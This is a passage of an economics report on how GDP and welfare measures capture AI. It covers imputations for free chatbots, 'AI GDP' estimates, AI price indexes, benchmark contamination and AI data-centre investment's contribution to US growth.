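| Household consumption | $100 of shoes | $100 of shoes and $5 of chatbot | $100 of shoes |
| Value added at the shoe company | $95 | $95 | $95 |
| Value added at the developer | $5 | $5 | $5 |
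| Household income from supplying attention | none | $5 | none |
| GDP | $100 | $105 | $100 |

A user at home receives a $5 service and supplies $5 of attention, which counts as income in kind. The developer gains $5 of output (the service) and $5 of input (the attention), so its value added stays the same. When someone uses the chatbot at work, the employer gains a $5 input and supplies $5 of attention, and these cancel too. If the chatbot helps the employer produce more, GDP already includes the extra output.

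Nakamura and colleagues treat the free version of a chatbot as marketing for the paid one. There is no outside advertiser, so the developer receives the user's attention, and the service is again valued at its cost. If a developer rents $10 of computing to answer free users at home, this method adds $10 to GDP, while the official rules add nothing. The imputation leaves out subscriptions and AI bundled into paid software because GDP already counts them.

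Nakamura and colleagues value content at production cost and leave out consumer surplus, so they can add their figures to GDP without changing what GDP measures.

The cost of advertising is easy to find because media companies report their advertising revenue. But companies do much of their marketing in-house, so Nakamura and colleagues estimate its cost from the pay of marketing specialists, scaled up to cover support staff, equipment and other expenses. For 2025 they put advertising-supported media at $538 billion and marketing-supported information at $951 billion. They then subtract costs that do nothing for users, such as selling and billing for advertising slots, which take up about a quarter of the money in digital media.

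This method could easily miss growth in free AI. From 2023 onwards, it extends the marketing total using the revenue of advertising and public relations firms. That revenue would hardly change if an AI developer doubled the computing it devoted to free users.

### What all free content adds to growth

The results cover everything that advertising or marketing pays for, including newspapers, television, radio, search engines, company websites and AI. The table combines growth figures from Nakamura and colleagues with productivity figures from BEA's *Estimating the Impact of "Free" AI Services on Growth and Productivity*, which summarizes the same research.

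| Percentage points added per year | Real GDP growth | TFP growth (private business) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1995 | 0.04 (from 1929) | 0.01 (from 1948) |
| 1995–2022 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 2022–2025 | 0.22 | 0.18 |

Nakamura and colleagues say AI is the likely cause of the jump after 2022. Another of their results allows a rough estimate of AI's contribution. Free content added an average of 0.15 points a year from 2015 to 2025. If it added 0.22 points a year in the last three years, it added about 0.12 a year in the first seven. The increase is about 0.1 points a year, or $30 billion of extra output each year in a $30 trillion economy.

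Free content added to real GDP growth mostly through falling prices. It raised nominal GDP growth by only 0.03 percentage points a year over that decade.

The TFP figures are lower because they count attention as an input. Television audiences grew from almost nothing in 1948, so viewing increased greatly along with the supply of programmes, and TFP barely changed. The working paper describes a slight fall in TFP before 1995, while the BEA summary describes a slight rise. The number of AI users more than quadrupled between 2022 and 2025, but the quantity of AI content, as the study measures it, grew even faster.

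These additions are small mainly because free digital content is weighted by its cost, which was about 3% of the economy in 2025. Americans spent nearly a third of their time online, and Nakamura and colleagues note that weighting by time instead would raise TFP growth dramatically. But most of what goes into an hour online is the user's own time, as with an hour in the park.

### The size of training data as a price index

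To turn spending on free AI into a quantity, Nakamura and colleagues need to know how fast its price is falling. Half of their index follows the price of cloud computing, which has been roughly flat. The other half rests on the size of the data sets that developers use to train AI, which have doubled every eight months:

growth in training data = 2^(12/8) = 2.83 times a year

implied fall in price = 1 − 1/2.83 = 65% a year

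average with flat cloud prices = 1 − √(0.35 × 1) = about 41% a year

Their recent growth figures assume the 41%, which is hard to defend as a price because training data is an input. A developer that doubles its data usually spends more on computing too, so some of what the index treats as a fall in price is higher spending. A model trained on twice as much text is also unlikely to be exactly twice as useful. But the index misses gains developers have made with little extra data, such as by letting models reason for longer before answering. Nakamura and colleagues call their estimates preliminary and expect the price decline to slow soon.

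The division between home and work is similarly shaky. The estimate splits AI use in the same way as other digital media, based on surveys from 2007 to 2016 that asked people how much of their internet time was personal, supplemented by later British data and the researchers' own judgement. The surveys predate ChatGPT, whose users may well divide their time differently. If the true share of use at home were twice the assumed share, the addition to GDP from free AI would double.

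### From electricity to "AI GDP"

Korinek and McKelvey start with the electricity that data centres use. For a given mix of chips, computing rises in proportion to power. They calculate how many hours the chips run from projections of power use and data on how much power each type of chip draws and how common it is. They then multiply those hours by each chip's rental price to get spending, and by its speed to get the amount of computing, which they express in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip.

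They assume that half of this computing goes to inference (running finished models to answer users) and half to training and research. Then they adjust each half for quality.

For inference, they use prices from OpenRouter, an online marketplace for AI models, to track the price per token of the cheapest model at each level of benchmark performance. That price fell about 97% a year. Models' answers also grew longer, by a factor of about 2.2 a year, so the price per answer fell more slowly, by 94% a year. At that rate, a dollar buys about 16 times as much AI each year. For training, they use an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls by about 65% a year.

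growth in inference = 2.45 (growth in spending) × 16 = about 39 times a year

growth in training = 3.1 (growth in computing) × 2.8 = about 9 times a year

In "AI GDP", Korinek and McKelvey imagine that all AI systems sit on an island that imports electricity and human labour, exports AI services and invests in new models. The island's GDP is what it produces minus what it imports. In 2025, it exported $164 billion of services and invested $110 billion in models. It imported $12 billion of electricity and $11 billion of labour, leaving a GDP of about $251 billion.

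| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI computing | $37 billion | $90 billion | $219 billion |
| Amount of computing, in H100s | 1.1 million | 3.4 million | 10.7 million |
| Nominal AI GDP | $42 billion | $102 billion | $251 billion |
| Real AI GDP, in 2023 dollars | $42 billion | $1.1 trillion | $31.2 trillion |

Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) describes the $250 billion as spending on computing power, but that spending was $219 billion. The $251 billion is also not a part of US GDP, because US GDP includes the wages of AI engineers, which the island's accounts subtract as imports, and nets out AI services that firms use to make other things, which the island's accounts count as exports.

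Nominal AI GDP grew about 145% a year and real AI GDP about 2,600%. The real growth rate is a poor measure of value, as the bottom row of the table shows. At 2023 prices, the AI that American data centres produced in 2025 would have cost $31 trillion, more than everything else the US economy produced. Nobody would have bought that much AI at those prices, just as no household would pay a tax preparer $100 every day.

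### Free use without a sale

Korinek and McKelvey base their estimates on computing rather than revenue, so they count an answer to a free user the same way as an answer to a subscriber. They rightly present this as a practical advantage. A developer could stop charging altogether without changing the result, as long as its computers kept running.

The drawback of Korinek and McKelvey's method is that its revenue figures are largely assumptions. They assume that AI services, including free answers, sell for 1.5 times the cost of the computing. This gives $68 billion of revenue for 2024, nearly ten times the roughly $7 billion that Collis and Brynjolfsson counted at four large developers. Some gap is expected, because American data centres also serve foreign customers and run AI inside other products. But a gap this wide suggests that much of the $68 billion is imputed value that no customer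 paid for directly.

### How much could be missing from GDP

Korinek and McKelvey also estimate an upper bound by assuming that all the improvement in AI quality passed straight into the final output of the US economy. Under that assumption, it would have added 2 percentage points to real GDP growth in 2024 and 4 points in 2025, roughly doubling growth or more.

These numbers depend a lot on how often statisticians update the weights. By the study's valuation, AI services were equal to about 0.1% of GDP in 2023, 0.2% in 2024 and 0.5% in 2025. A Fisher index with one reading a year turns a 39-fold increase in a product of that size into boosts close to the published 2 and 4 points. With monthly readings, the same prices and spending give only about 0.4 points in 2024 and 1 point in 2025, and the difference is the error that annual readings cause when a price collapses.

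Even the smaller figures assume that a firm using AI that is 16 times better per dollar gets 16 times as much out of it. If that were happening, the gain would show up in the firm's own sales, and GDP would already include it. But Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth appears small so far, and that the recent pickup probably has older causes.

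Nakamura and colleagues avoid this problem by adding only what households use. The dollar estimates in the two studies are closer than their headlines suggest. Both studies value AI at close to its cost, and they differ mainly over which uses to count and how fast the price is falling.

### Four price indexes for the same product

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used 21,024 listed prices for AI models to test how much the choice of price index matters. A matched-model index, which follows each model's own price from month to month, fell only 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, because developers rarely cut the price of an existing model. Instead, they released better models at similar prices. A matched-model index does not capture that improvement, because a new model has no earlier price to compare. A hedonic index, which adjusts for benchmark scores, fell about 40%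 a year, with a margin of error from 10% to 59%.

Suppose that free AI used at home costs $30 billion a year to provide, about 0.1% of US GDP, and that this sum stays constant. With frequent readings, its addition to real growth is

share of GDP × ln(old price ÷ new price)

| How the index measures price | Fall per year | Added to GDP growth |
|---|---|---|
| Following each model's own price | 7% | 0.01 points |
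| Adjusting all listed prices for benchmark scores | 40% | 0.05 points |
| Averaging training-data growth with cloud prices | 41% | 0.05 points |
| Following the cheapest model at each benchmark level | 94% | 0.28 points |

The choice of index changes the estimate almost fortyfold. American statisticians currently use the matched-model method for software in the consumer price index, so the official treatment of paid AI is likely to be nearer the top of the table. The two middle rows agree mostly by coincidence, because they cover different years and measure different things.

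The 94% is an outlier partly because it follows the cheapest model. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), who collected the prices behind it in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that open-source models, whose developers let anyone run them, are about 90% cheaper than closed models with the same measured intelligence, yet account for less than 30% of the tokens people use. Most buyers evidently want something the benchmarks don't measure, such as reliability or a supplier they trust. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), a summary of a talk on the same research, the average price buyers paid per token stayed roughly flat. Buyers were getting better models for their money, but not all of them were switching to the cheapest one.

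Other estimates that average across models show slower declines. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that prices halve every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, or fall by 47% and 36% a year. An OECD index that Zhu cites fell about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, or roughly 58% a year. By contrast, the research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. This is close to Korinek and McKelvey's figure, and it also tracks the cheapest way to reach that level.

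An average is the better guide for a national deflator, since statisticians need to deflate everyone's spending, not only that of the buyers who seek out the lowest prices. If the price of inference fell 40% a year instead of 94%, its output would have grown about 310% a year instead of 3,800%, which is still extremely fast. Korinek and McKelvey are right that their main finding, that AI output is growing far faster than spending on it, doesn't depend on the exact deflator, but the 2,000% figure does.

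### What benchmark scores can support

A price index requires a measure of how much better one model is than another, which a ranking can't provide. Zhu's capability scale links older and newer models through ten benchmarks. Six of them showed patterns consistent with test questions having leaked into the training data. When Zhu removed those six and recalculated everything, the models stayed in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.998, but the distances between them changed. Under one of the study's corrections for measurement error, the annual price decline shrank from 53% to 30%.

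So two teams could agree on which AI models are best and still publish very different figures for real output. Korinek and McKelvey's method is vulnerable to the same problem because it also uses benchmarks to define levels of performance. If a cheap model scores as well as an expensive one only because the test leaked, their index will show a steep fall in price that no user experiences.

Prices also fall unevenly. In Zhu's main index, two months in 2025 account for half of the decline, and the biggest drops came when developers introduced cheap new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano. From January to July 2026 the index didn't fall, although developers kept releasing stronger models. An agency that extrapolated 2025's rate of decline into 2026 would have overstated growth considerably.

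Tokens may be the wrong unit, because users want finished tasks and newer models often use more tokens to finish one. Zhu tried to calculate a price per completed task but couldn't tell from the data whether it had risen or fallen. The token counts all came from the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to assume that each model had used the same number in every earlier month. Korinek and McKelvey's adjustment for longer answers accounts for the extra tokens only on average, and longer answers to benchmark questions aren't necessarily typical of the answers people get at home.

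### An even split that nobody has observed

Korinek and McKelvey had almost no data on how developers divide their computing, and based the even split on anecdotal accounts. It largely sets their headline number for 2024:

(0.5 × 3,798%) + (0.5 × 782%) = 2,290%

Growth would have been about 3,200% if 80% of the computing had gone to inference, and about 1,400% if 80% had gone to training. Keeping the even split but using a Fisher index instead of a plain average gives about 1,750%.

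Nominal AI GDP varies much less. Under the same two alternatives, it ranges from about $225 billion to $277 billion in 2025, because a given amount of computing costs the same however the developer uses it.

It would be a bigger problem if the split of computing between inference and developing new models changed over time. If inference rose from 50% to 60% of computing in one year, AI services for users would be a fifth higher than the study assumes, and investment in new models would be a fifth lower. Power use alone can't show whether a developer is serving many more people or preparing a much stronger model.

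### Proposals for an AI satellite account

Korinek and McKelvey suggest that statistical agencies use measures like theirs in a satellite account, which would leave GDP unchanged. BEA has produced satellite accounts for other subjects. BEA's *Digital Economy* lists estimates, published in December 2023, that run up to 2022, when the digital economy made up 10% of GDP.

An account for AI would be harder to build. In *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP*, BEA economists Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026) explain that statisticians would first pick out the relevant products from the detailed tables behind GDP, then estimate what share of each is AI. Those tables are detailed enough to separate three kinds of powered saw blade for woodworking, but they have no category that is purely AI. They group AI chips with other chips, and AI programs with other software. A government survey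 asked companies about AI research in 2019, and 2,590 reported some spending, but the survey hasn't asked consistently since. Statisticians would have to rely on company reports or buy private data for both prices and sales. New official surveys would take many years.

BEA is going ahead regardless. In June, its director promised to publish experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy within the year (Arora, 2026). In late November, BEA still listed them as planned for 2026, now using the term "super intelligence", which a presidential order in September had substituted for "artificial intelligence" throughout the executive branch. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) has similar plans. Its *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account* (September 2026) lists the obstacles, including the difficulty of assigning AI systems to countries.

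Neither plan would necessarily put a value on free AI. Arora describes the American statistics as covering data centre construction, algorithm development, energy use and other parts of AI production. Such an account could show how much the country spends on making AI without showing how much of that AI households get free. To measure that share, BEA would have to add an imputation like the one its economists have tested, and it would need to know how much computing serves free users and how many of them are at home. Developers could supply the first figure from their own records, but the second would take a survey, which would still be much simpler than one asking people what they would accept to give up AI.

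## Measures of welfare that include time, health and home production

Economists have also tried to measure how well off people are overall, rather than valuing products one at a time. These measures count things that have no price, such as free time, unpaid work at home and extra years of life. Two hypothetical cases show how AI would affect these measures.

In the first case, a free AI tutor takes over homework help that a parent used to give. The child uses it for one hour a week, 40 weeks a year, and learns as much as before. The parent gains two hours a week, or 80 hours a year, and values each hour at $20. The tutor is therefore worth $1,600 a year to the family, or 2% of its $80,000 annual consumption. If one family in ten has such a tutor, the gain is 0.2% of the country's consumption.

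In the second case, researchers use AI to find a treatment that costs almost nothing and lengthens the average life by 1%, from 80 years to 80.8. GDP would barely change in either case.

### Valuing the hours people spend

When one more search or one more film costs no extra money, the main cost of using it is time. *Time Use and Household-Centric Measurement of Welfare in the Digital Economy* (2021) applies this to subscription bundles as well as to services that users pay for with their attention. In 2006 the economists Austan Goolsbee and Peter Klenow used the same idea to value the internet. They treated an hour online as costing whatever that hour was worth to the user elsewhere. To judge how sensitive people were to this cost, they compared the time that people with high and low wages spent online. A simplified version, with a straight-line demand curve, is

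full cost = money paid + (hours of use × value of an hour)

consumer surplus = full cost ÷ (2 × elasticity)

The elasticity is the percentage by which internet use falls when its full cost rises 1%. Someone who spends seven hours a week online, values an hour at $20 and pays $300 a year for access has a full cost of about $7,600 a year. With an elasticity of 1.5, the surplus is about $2,500 a year. *Expanded GDP for Welfare Measurement in the 21st Century* (Hulten and Nakamura, 2021) reports that Goolsbee and Klenow estimated the surplus at $2,500 to $3,800.

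The method works best for things people enjoy spending time on. It works less well for AI, because a tool that saves time may be worth most when people use it least. If the child's hours are also worth $20 each, the formula values the tutor at about $270 a year, a sixth of what the parent gains. If a better tutor then teaches the same lessons in half the time, the formula's value drops to about $130. A new estimate of the elasticity wouldn't help much, because a family that needs a fixed amount of homework done has an elasticity near zero, which makes the formula give an almost infinite surplus. The formula also assigns almost no value to the life-saving treatment, since swallowing a pill takes seconds.

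Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, instead valued the time that search engines save. In an experiment at the University of Michigan, students took an average of 7 minutes to answer a question with a search engine and 22 minutes with the university library. Varian calculated that search was worth roughly $500 a year per person. This method would value the tutor at its full $1,600. But it requires knowing what people would have done without the tool, and few would have gone to a library for most of the questions they now type into a search engine. When Varian asked people what they would pay for search engines, the average answer was $36 a year.

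### Getting more out of the same purchases

Hulten and Nakamura's expanded GDP gives households a technology of their own. They borrow the idea from the economist Kelvin Lancaster, who argued in 1966 that people don't want goods for their own sake. They combine goods into things they do want, as a cook turns groceries into dinner. A better recipe makes a better dinner from the same groceries, and no market transaction records the improvement. If this household technology improves by a fraction θ, then

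expanded GDP = (1 + θ) × GDP = GDP + V

where V is the most that people would pay for the improvement. Hulten and Nakamura's example is a free app that steers drivers around traffic jams. Drivers buy less petrol, so the app appears in GDP as a fall in output, while expanded GDP adds what the app is worth to them.

Hulten and Nakamura estimate the missing value of free digital information in the United States at between $100 billion and well over $1 trillion. In a thought experiment that also corrected errors in price indexes, growth was one percentage point higher, though they stress that this is not their best guess.

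Medicine provides more convincing examples. Taking aspirin for 12 weeks after a stroke or ministroke cuts the risk of another stroke or a heart attack in that period from 4.3% to 1.9%. At a cent a tablet, preventing one stroke or heart attack costs about $40, which is all that GDP records. Another study found that medical prices, adjusted for how patients fared, fell 4.8% a year relative to general inflation between 2001 and 2014. Health care was 17% to 20% of US consumer spending, so using those prices would raise annual growth in real consumption by almost a percentage point.

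Expanded GDP would include the tutor's full 0.2% of consumption. Counting the treatment requires a value for a year of life. *Population and Welfare* (Adhami, Bils and colleagues, 2025) weighs population growth against growth in consumption per head, using a value-of-life factor that has averaged nearly 3 across countries since 1960. With a factor of 3, living 1% longer is worth about as much as consuming 3% more every year. The factor is probably higher in a rich country today, so 3% is a cautious estimate.

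The main difficulty is measuring V. GDP draws on a regular flow of transactions, but estimates of willingness to pay come from occasional studies, as *Is GDP Becoming Obsolete?* (Hulten and Nakamura, 2022) acknowledges. Averages can also mislead. If a new treatment lets doctors help patients they previously couldn't, the average success rate may fall, and medicine will appear to have got worse. θ can also be negative, for instance when pollution harms people. It might also be negative for a tutor that simply gives students the answers.

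### Comparing whole lives

Jones and Klenow (2016), in *Beyond GDP?*, combine consumption, leisure, mortality and inequality in one index. They imagine someone who will live the life of a random person in some country, without knowing whether that person will be rich or poor or die young. The index is the factor by which American consumption would have to change to make a random American life exactly as attractive as a random life in the other country. In simplified form, the value of a random life is

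life expectancy × (b + ln(consumption) + value of leisure − ½ × variance of ln(consumption))

The constant b sets the value of being alive at all. The last term lowers welfare when consumption is unequal, because an extra dollar matters less to the rich than to the poor.

France's GDP per person was 67% of the American figure, but its score on the index was 92%. French people lived longer, worked fewer hours and had more equal consumption.

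If the value-of-life factor (the expression in brackets) equals 3, the treatment raises the index by about 3%. The increase is the same whatever the treatment costs and whether or not anyone knows that AI helped to find it.

The tutor doesn't change the index. Jones and Klenow count all time outside paid work as leisure, including time spent on home production, so a parent who reads a novel instead of teaching fractions has the same amount of leisure as before. If the parent does 80 hours of paid work instead, consumption rises but leisure falls, and the two changes largely cancel. A tutor that taught the child more than the parent could might eventually raise the index by raising the child's wages.

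Jones and Klenow also acknowledge, in their *Appendix for "Beyond GDP?"* (2016), that the index captures transitions poorly. It uses one year's data and assumes that the death rate at each age will not change. A drug that saves heart-attack patients lowers death rates immediately, but one that people start taking at 50 to prevent dementia at 80 could take thirty years to show its full effect. Trammell notes that the index also inherits the path dependence of real GDP because it contains real consumption.

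### What people pay to avoid a risk of death

Nathan Rothschild, probably the richest man in the world, died in 1836 of an infection that antibiotics could now cure. Trammell and Jones use his case to show that wealth is a poor measure of welfare when the most valuable goods don't exist yet. Their measure starts from how much people will pay to stay alive.

If people would each pay $1,370 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, the value of a statistical life, or VSL, is $13.7 million. The US Department of Transportation used that figure in 2024. Economists often estimate the VSL from the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs. People who enjoy their lives more should pay more to keep them, whether the enjoyment comes from things they buy, free AI or good weather. But they will also pay more if they have so much money that another dollar hardly matters. So

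VSL = lifetime utility ÷ marginal utility of money

where lifetime utility is the satisfaction people expect from the rest of their lives, and the marginal utility of money is the satisfaction from one more dollar. Interest rates make it possible to separate the two. Saving a dollar means giving up some satisfaction now for a dollar plus interest later. People who are content with how much they save must therefore expect the marginal utility of money to fall each year by the interest rate, *i*, minus the rate at which they discount the future, ρ. This gives

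growth in lifetime utility = growth in VSL + ρ − *i*

Everything in the formula is in current dollars, so it needs no deflator and no list of new products. Trammell and Jones set ρ at 1% and *i* at the interest rate on US Treasury bills plus one percentage point.

| Annual growth, United States | VSL | Interest rate | Lifetime utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1950 | 10.6% | 1.5% | 10.1% |
| 1950–1960 | 3.2% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
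| 1960–1970 | 11.5% | 5.2% | 7.4% |
| 1970–1980 | 9.6% | 7.5% | 3.0% |
| 1980–2024 | 3.4% | 4.9% | −0.5% |

Over the whole period, lifetime utility rises almost sevenfold, compared with roughly a doubling when economists infer it from real consumption. But the last row implies that it fell by about a fifth between 1980 and 2024, which is hard to believe because Americans gained the internet and several years of life expectancy in that time. The most likely cause is the change in data source. The figures up to 1980 come from one study of young men that used the same method throughout, while the 2024 figure is the government's. Trammell had worried in *Utility Growth and the VSL* that joining them might reveal little, because different methods give such different values.

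The interest rate matters just as much. An error of one percentage point, compounded over 84 years, changes the final level by a factor of 2.3. Trammell and Jones find that if the right rate is four points above the Treasury bill rate, lifetime utility has fallen by more than half since 1940.

The value of a statistical life (VSL) can also change for reasons unrelated to the quality of life. Trammell suggests that people may have become more averse to death because they stopped believing in heaven, or may have started to overestimate the dangers of some jobs.

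In principle, the measure covers both AI cases. If the marginal utility of money stays the same, the treatment raises lifetime utility and the VSL by about 1%, or $137,000. With a value-of-life factor of 3, the tutor's 0.2% of consumption is worth about 0.07% of lifetime utility, which would add about $9,000 to the VSL. No existing study could detect a change that small. A one-point error in a single year's interest rate would shift the estimate by fifteen times that amount.

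### How late the data would arrive

| | Free AI tutor | Life-lengthening treatment | When the data would arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours spent using it | 0.03% of consumption | almost nothing | the following summer for US time diaries; later for the elasticity |
| Expanded GDP | 0.2% of consumption | about 3% of consumption | whenever researchers run a suitable study |
| Jones–Klenow index | no change at first | about 3% of consumption | a year or more after death rates fall |
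| Trammell–Jones measure | 0.07% of lifetime utility | about 1% of lifetime utility | with the next comparable VSL estimate, historically a decade or more |

The Trammell–Jones measure has the slowest data of the four, but it is the only one that could move before the treatment reaches patients. A 30-year-old who expects a cure to be available by 60 has more to lose from an accident today. The measure would move early only if workers believed in the cure and demanded higher pay for dangerous jobs as a result, and their beliefs could be wrong. Trammell considers whether young men in 1940 put a low value on their lives because they expected to die in the war. Most would have been too pessimistic, since American men aged 25 that year lived another 42.5 years on average.

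The biggest obstacle to measuring the value of an AI tutor is that statisticians know little about what happens inside households. Surveys of AI users record what people ask for, but not how long a chore used to take or what the family does with the time saved. A time diary might show that a parent spent 20 minutes on homework instead of an hour, but it wouldn't show whether the reason was a chatbot or an easier worksheet.

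Extending the accounts to cover unpaid work could even make the tutor look harmful. Statisticians often value home production by multiplying the hours people spend on it by a wage. When the tutor replaces the parent's 80 hours of teaching, recorded home production falls by $1,600, even though the child learns just as much. Nakamura and colleagues value one kind of unpaid production, the content that amateurs post online, at $407 billion for 2025. But they don't model how households produce things, so they can't calculate whether free AI makes families more productive.

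An experiment could answer that question for tutoring. Researchers could give AI tutors to a randomly chosen half of a group of families, then collect time diaries and test scores from all of them. Within a school year, they would know how many hours the tutors saved and whether the children who had them learned as much as those who didn't.

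## What the US accounts have recorded of the AI boom

Families who use a free AI tutor leave no sales record, but AI developers also have paying customers, whose spending has grown rapidly. Anthropic, the US developer of Claude, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). By July, Anthropic and OpenAI together were bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

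### How free AI is

Household subscriptions are probably a small part of that $100 billion. The roughly 50 million people who subscribed to ChatGPT in February would bring in $12 billion a year if each paid $20 a month. Even if that sum had doubled by July, about three-quarters of the two companies' revenue would have come from other sources, presumably mostly businesses.

Most users pay nothing, but the value they get for free is no longer far larger than what developers earn. In 2024 the estimated consumer surplus from AI in the United States was $97 billion, about 14 times the $7 billion revenue of four large developers. By July 2026 the estimate was $183 billion, less than twice the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic alone. The comparison is loose, because the 2026 revenue is worldwide and the surplus is estimated from hypothetical offers to Americans. Still, the description of AI's main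 products as free now fits households much better than businesses.

Some payments from businesses count towards GDP instead of being excluded as intermediate purchases. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) gives two examples. A foreign firm's use of an American data centre is an export. If OpenAI rents Amazon's computers to train a model, the rent counts as investment because it is part of OpenAI's research and development.

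In January, Carpinelli and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume that a large share of AI services went to final users, since few ordinary firms had made much use of AI. The subscription calculation makes that less plausible now. But ordinary firms' spending on AI can also count in GDP as investment, because the recorded cost of software they write for themselves in principle includes what they spend on AI.

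These sums are still small relative to the whole economy. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by $15.6 billion over the year, or about $62 billion at an annual rate. If every dollar of that had been new American output, it would have added only 0.2 percentage points to nominal GDP growth.

### From a data centre to GDP

So far, AI has affected GDP much more through construction and equipment than through sales. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the investment firm Apollo expected the largest data-centre owners to invest about $646 billion in 2026, roughly 2% of US GDP.

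Carpinelli and colleagues put the cost of installing one modern rack of AI chips at about $4.5 million. The server itself accounts for two-thirds of that, and the rest goes on land, buildings, power and cooling. If the server comes from Mexico and everything else is American, then

$4.5 million of investment − $3 million of imports = $1.5 million added to GDP

The true figure is slightly lower because GDP leaves out purchases of land. The subtraction only removes foreign output that the investment figure had included, so it doesn't mean that imports harm the economy.

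Once running, the rack rents for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year and costs about $0.2 million to operate, so it pays for itself within a year if customers rent it full-time at list prices. Carpinelli and colleagues concluded that sales of AI services could soon add about as much to GDP as the investment had. By July, however, OpenAI and Anthropic were earning less than a sixth of what Apollo expected data-centre owners to invest that year. Other companies also sell AI, so the gap is narrower than this, but assuming list prices and full use probably made the forecast too optimistic. If a developer uses the rack to answer free users, GDP includes the rack's construction but not the answers.

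Soto and other Federal Reserve economists estimated the boom's overall contribution to growth. They added up investment in software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then subtracted net imports of computers, peripherals and parts.

An annualized rate is the growth there would be if a quarter's pace continued for a year. Axios reported the results for two quarters:

| Percentage points of annualized GDP growth | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 |
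|---|---|---|
| Investment, before subtracting imports | 0.75 | 1.18 |
| Net imports of computers and parts | −0.61 | −0.45 |
| Contribution to growth | 0.14 | 0.73 |

Companies spent heavily on AI hardware at the end of 2025, but most of the economic boost went to the countries that made the hardware. AI-related products were 23% of all US imports that year, up from 15% in 2023, according to research by the economist Michael Waugh that Axios cites.

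The subtraction requires some guesswork. Trade figures don't show which imported computers went to data centres and which to households, so Soto and colleagues scaled the trade figures down. For imports, they used the share of capital goods in all imports of capital and consumer goods. That ratio could easily be wrong for computers. The investment categories also include office computers and power lines that have nothing to do with AI, and they leave out networking equipment, which data centres need.

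### Why estimates of AI's share of growth differ

TMGM's *US GDP* reports that the bank TD Securities estimated AI had *reduced* growth by almost 0.6 percentage points in the same final quarter of 2025. TD's figure for investment, 0.7 points, is nearly the same as the Fed economists'. But TD subtracted 1.3 points for imports, partly because it included semiconductors.

A negative contribution is suspicious because buying an imported server can't lower GDP. The purchase and the import cancel out. The calculation probably included some imports without the matching purchases. For example, if a company imports chips in December and installs them in February, fourth-quarter GDP includes them as an addition to inventories. An estimate based only on fixed investment and imports would leave out that addition and come out negative.

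Estimates for the first half of 2025 vary just as much. Carpinelli and colleagues quote two that ignored imports, one from the economist Jason Furman and one from the research firm Evercore ISI, and add two of their own.

| What the estimate counts | Share of US growth, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Information equipment and software, ignoring imports (Furman) | 92% |
| AI investment, ignoring imports (Evercore ISI) | 70% |
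| Value added by technology industries (Carpinelli and colleagues) | about 40% |
| Technology investment minus technology imports (Carpinelli and colleagues) | about 28% |

The top two figures describe where demand came from and the bottom two where American output came from, so none of them is simply wrong. The value-added figure is the most useful for judging whether the accounts can detect AI, because it includes sales of AI services as well as investment. But it covers the whole technology sector, including work unrelated to AI.

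Estimates that ignore imports are still common. Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, found that technology investment accounted for 44% to 50% of growth over the year to the second quarter of 2026, depending on what he included.

AI's share of growth also depends on total growth, which can be close to zero. TD used a growth figure of 1.4% for the last quarter of 2025, so the Fed economists' 0.14 points would have been a tenth of it. Statisticians have since revised that figure down to 0.2%, which would make the same 0.14 points 70% of growth without any change in AI. Percentage points are a safer guide. Carpinelli and colleagues found net contributions of roughly 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2 points in the first three quarters of 2025. Pantheon Macroeconomics, a research firm that Fortune quotes, put the average for the same period at 0.3 points, out of total growth of 2.5%.

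Goldman Sachs analysts estimated that AI infrastructure had added $160 billion to "true GDP" since 2022 but only $45 billion to measured GDP (Lichtenberg, 2025, *AI has added $160 billion to ‘true GDP’ since 2022*). They objected partly to GDP's treatment of semiconductors as intermediate products. That treatment alone doesn't leave output out of GDP, because the price of a finished server includes its chips. Output would be missed if statisticians mistook the server itself for an intermediate product, which Carpinelli and colleagues also consider possible.

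The US accounts can also miss a lot of AI output that customers pay for, such as American chip design. Suppose Nvidia pays a Taiwanese factory $10,000 to make a chip that reaches an American data centre for $30,000. The $20,000 difference is American output and should appear in the accounts as an export of services. If it doesn't, the $30,000 import cancels the $30,000 investment, and GDP leaves out Nvidia's work.

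All of these estimates add up spending, and none shows how the economy would have done without AI. Some of the electricians and steel used for data centres might otherwise have gone into housing, where investment fell at a 3.3% annual rate in the third quarter of 2026 (Wiseman, 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*). On the other hand, rising AI shares encouraged their owners to spend more. Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* cites an estimate that about half of the growth in consumption in 2025 came from increased wealth. Only some of that wealth came from AI, and the accounts record the resulting spending as restaurant meals and holidays, without linking it to AI.

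### Growth and productivity in late 2026

US GDP grew at an annualized rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Brown (2026), *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. Growth had been 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025 and about 2% in each of the next two quarters. Over those four quarters, output rose by about 2.2%, which is ordinary for the United States. A running estimate of fourth-quarter growth, cited by Chinn (2026) in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*, was 2.9%.

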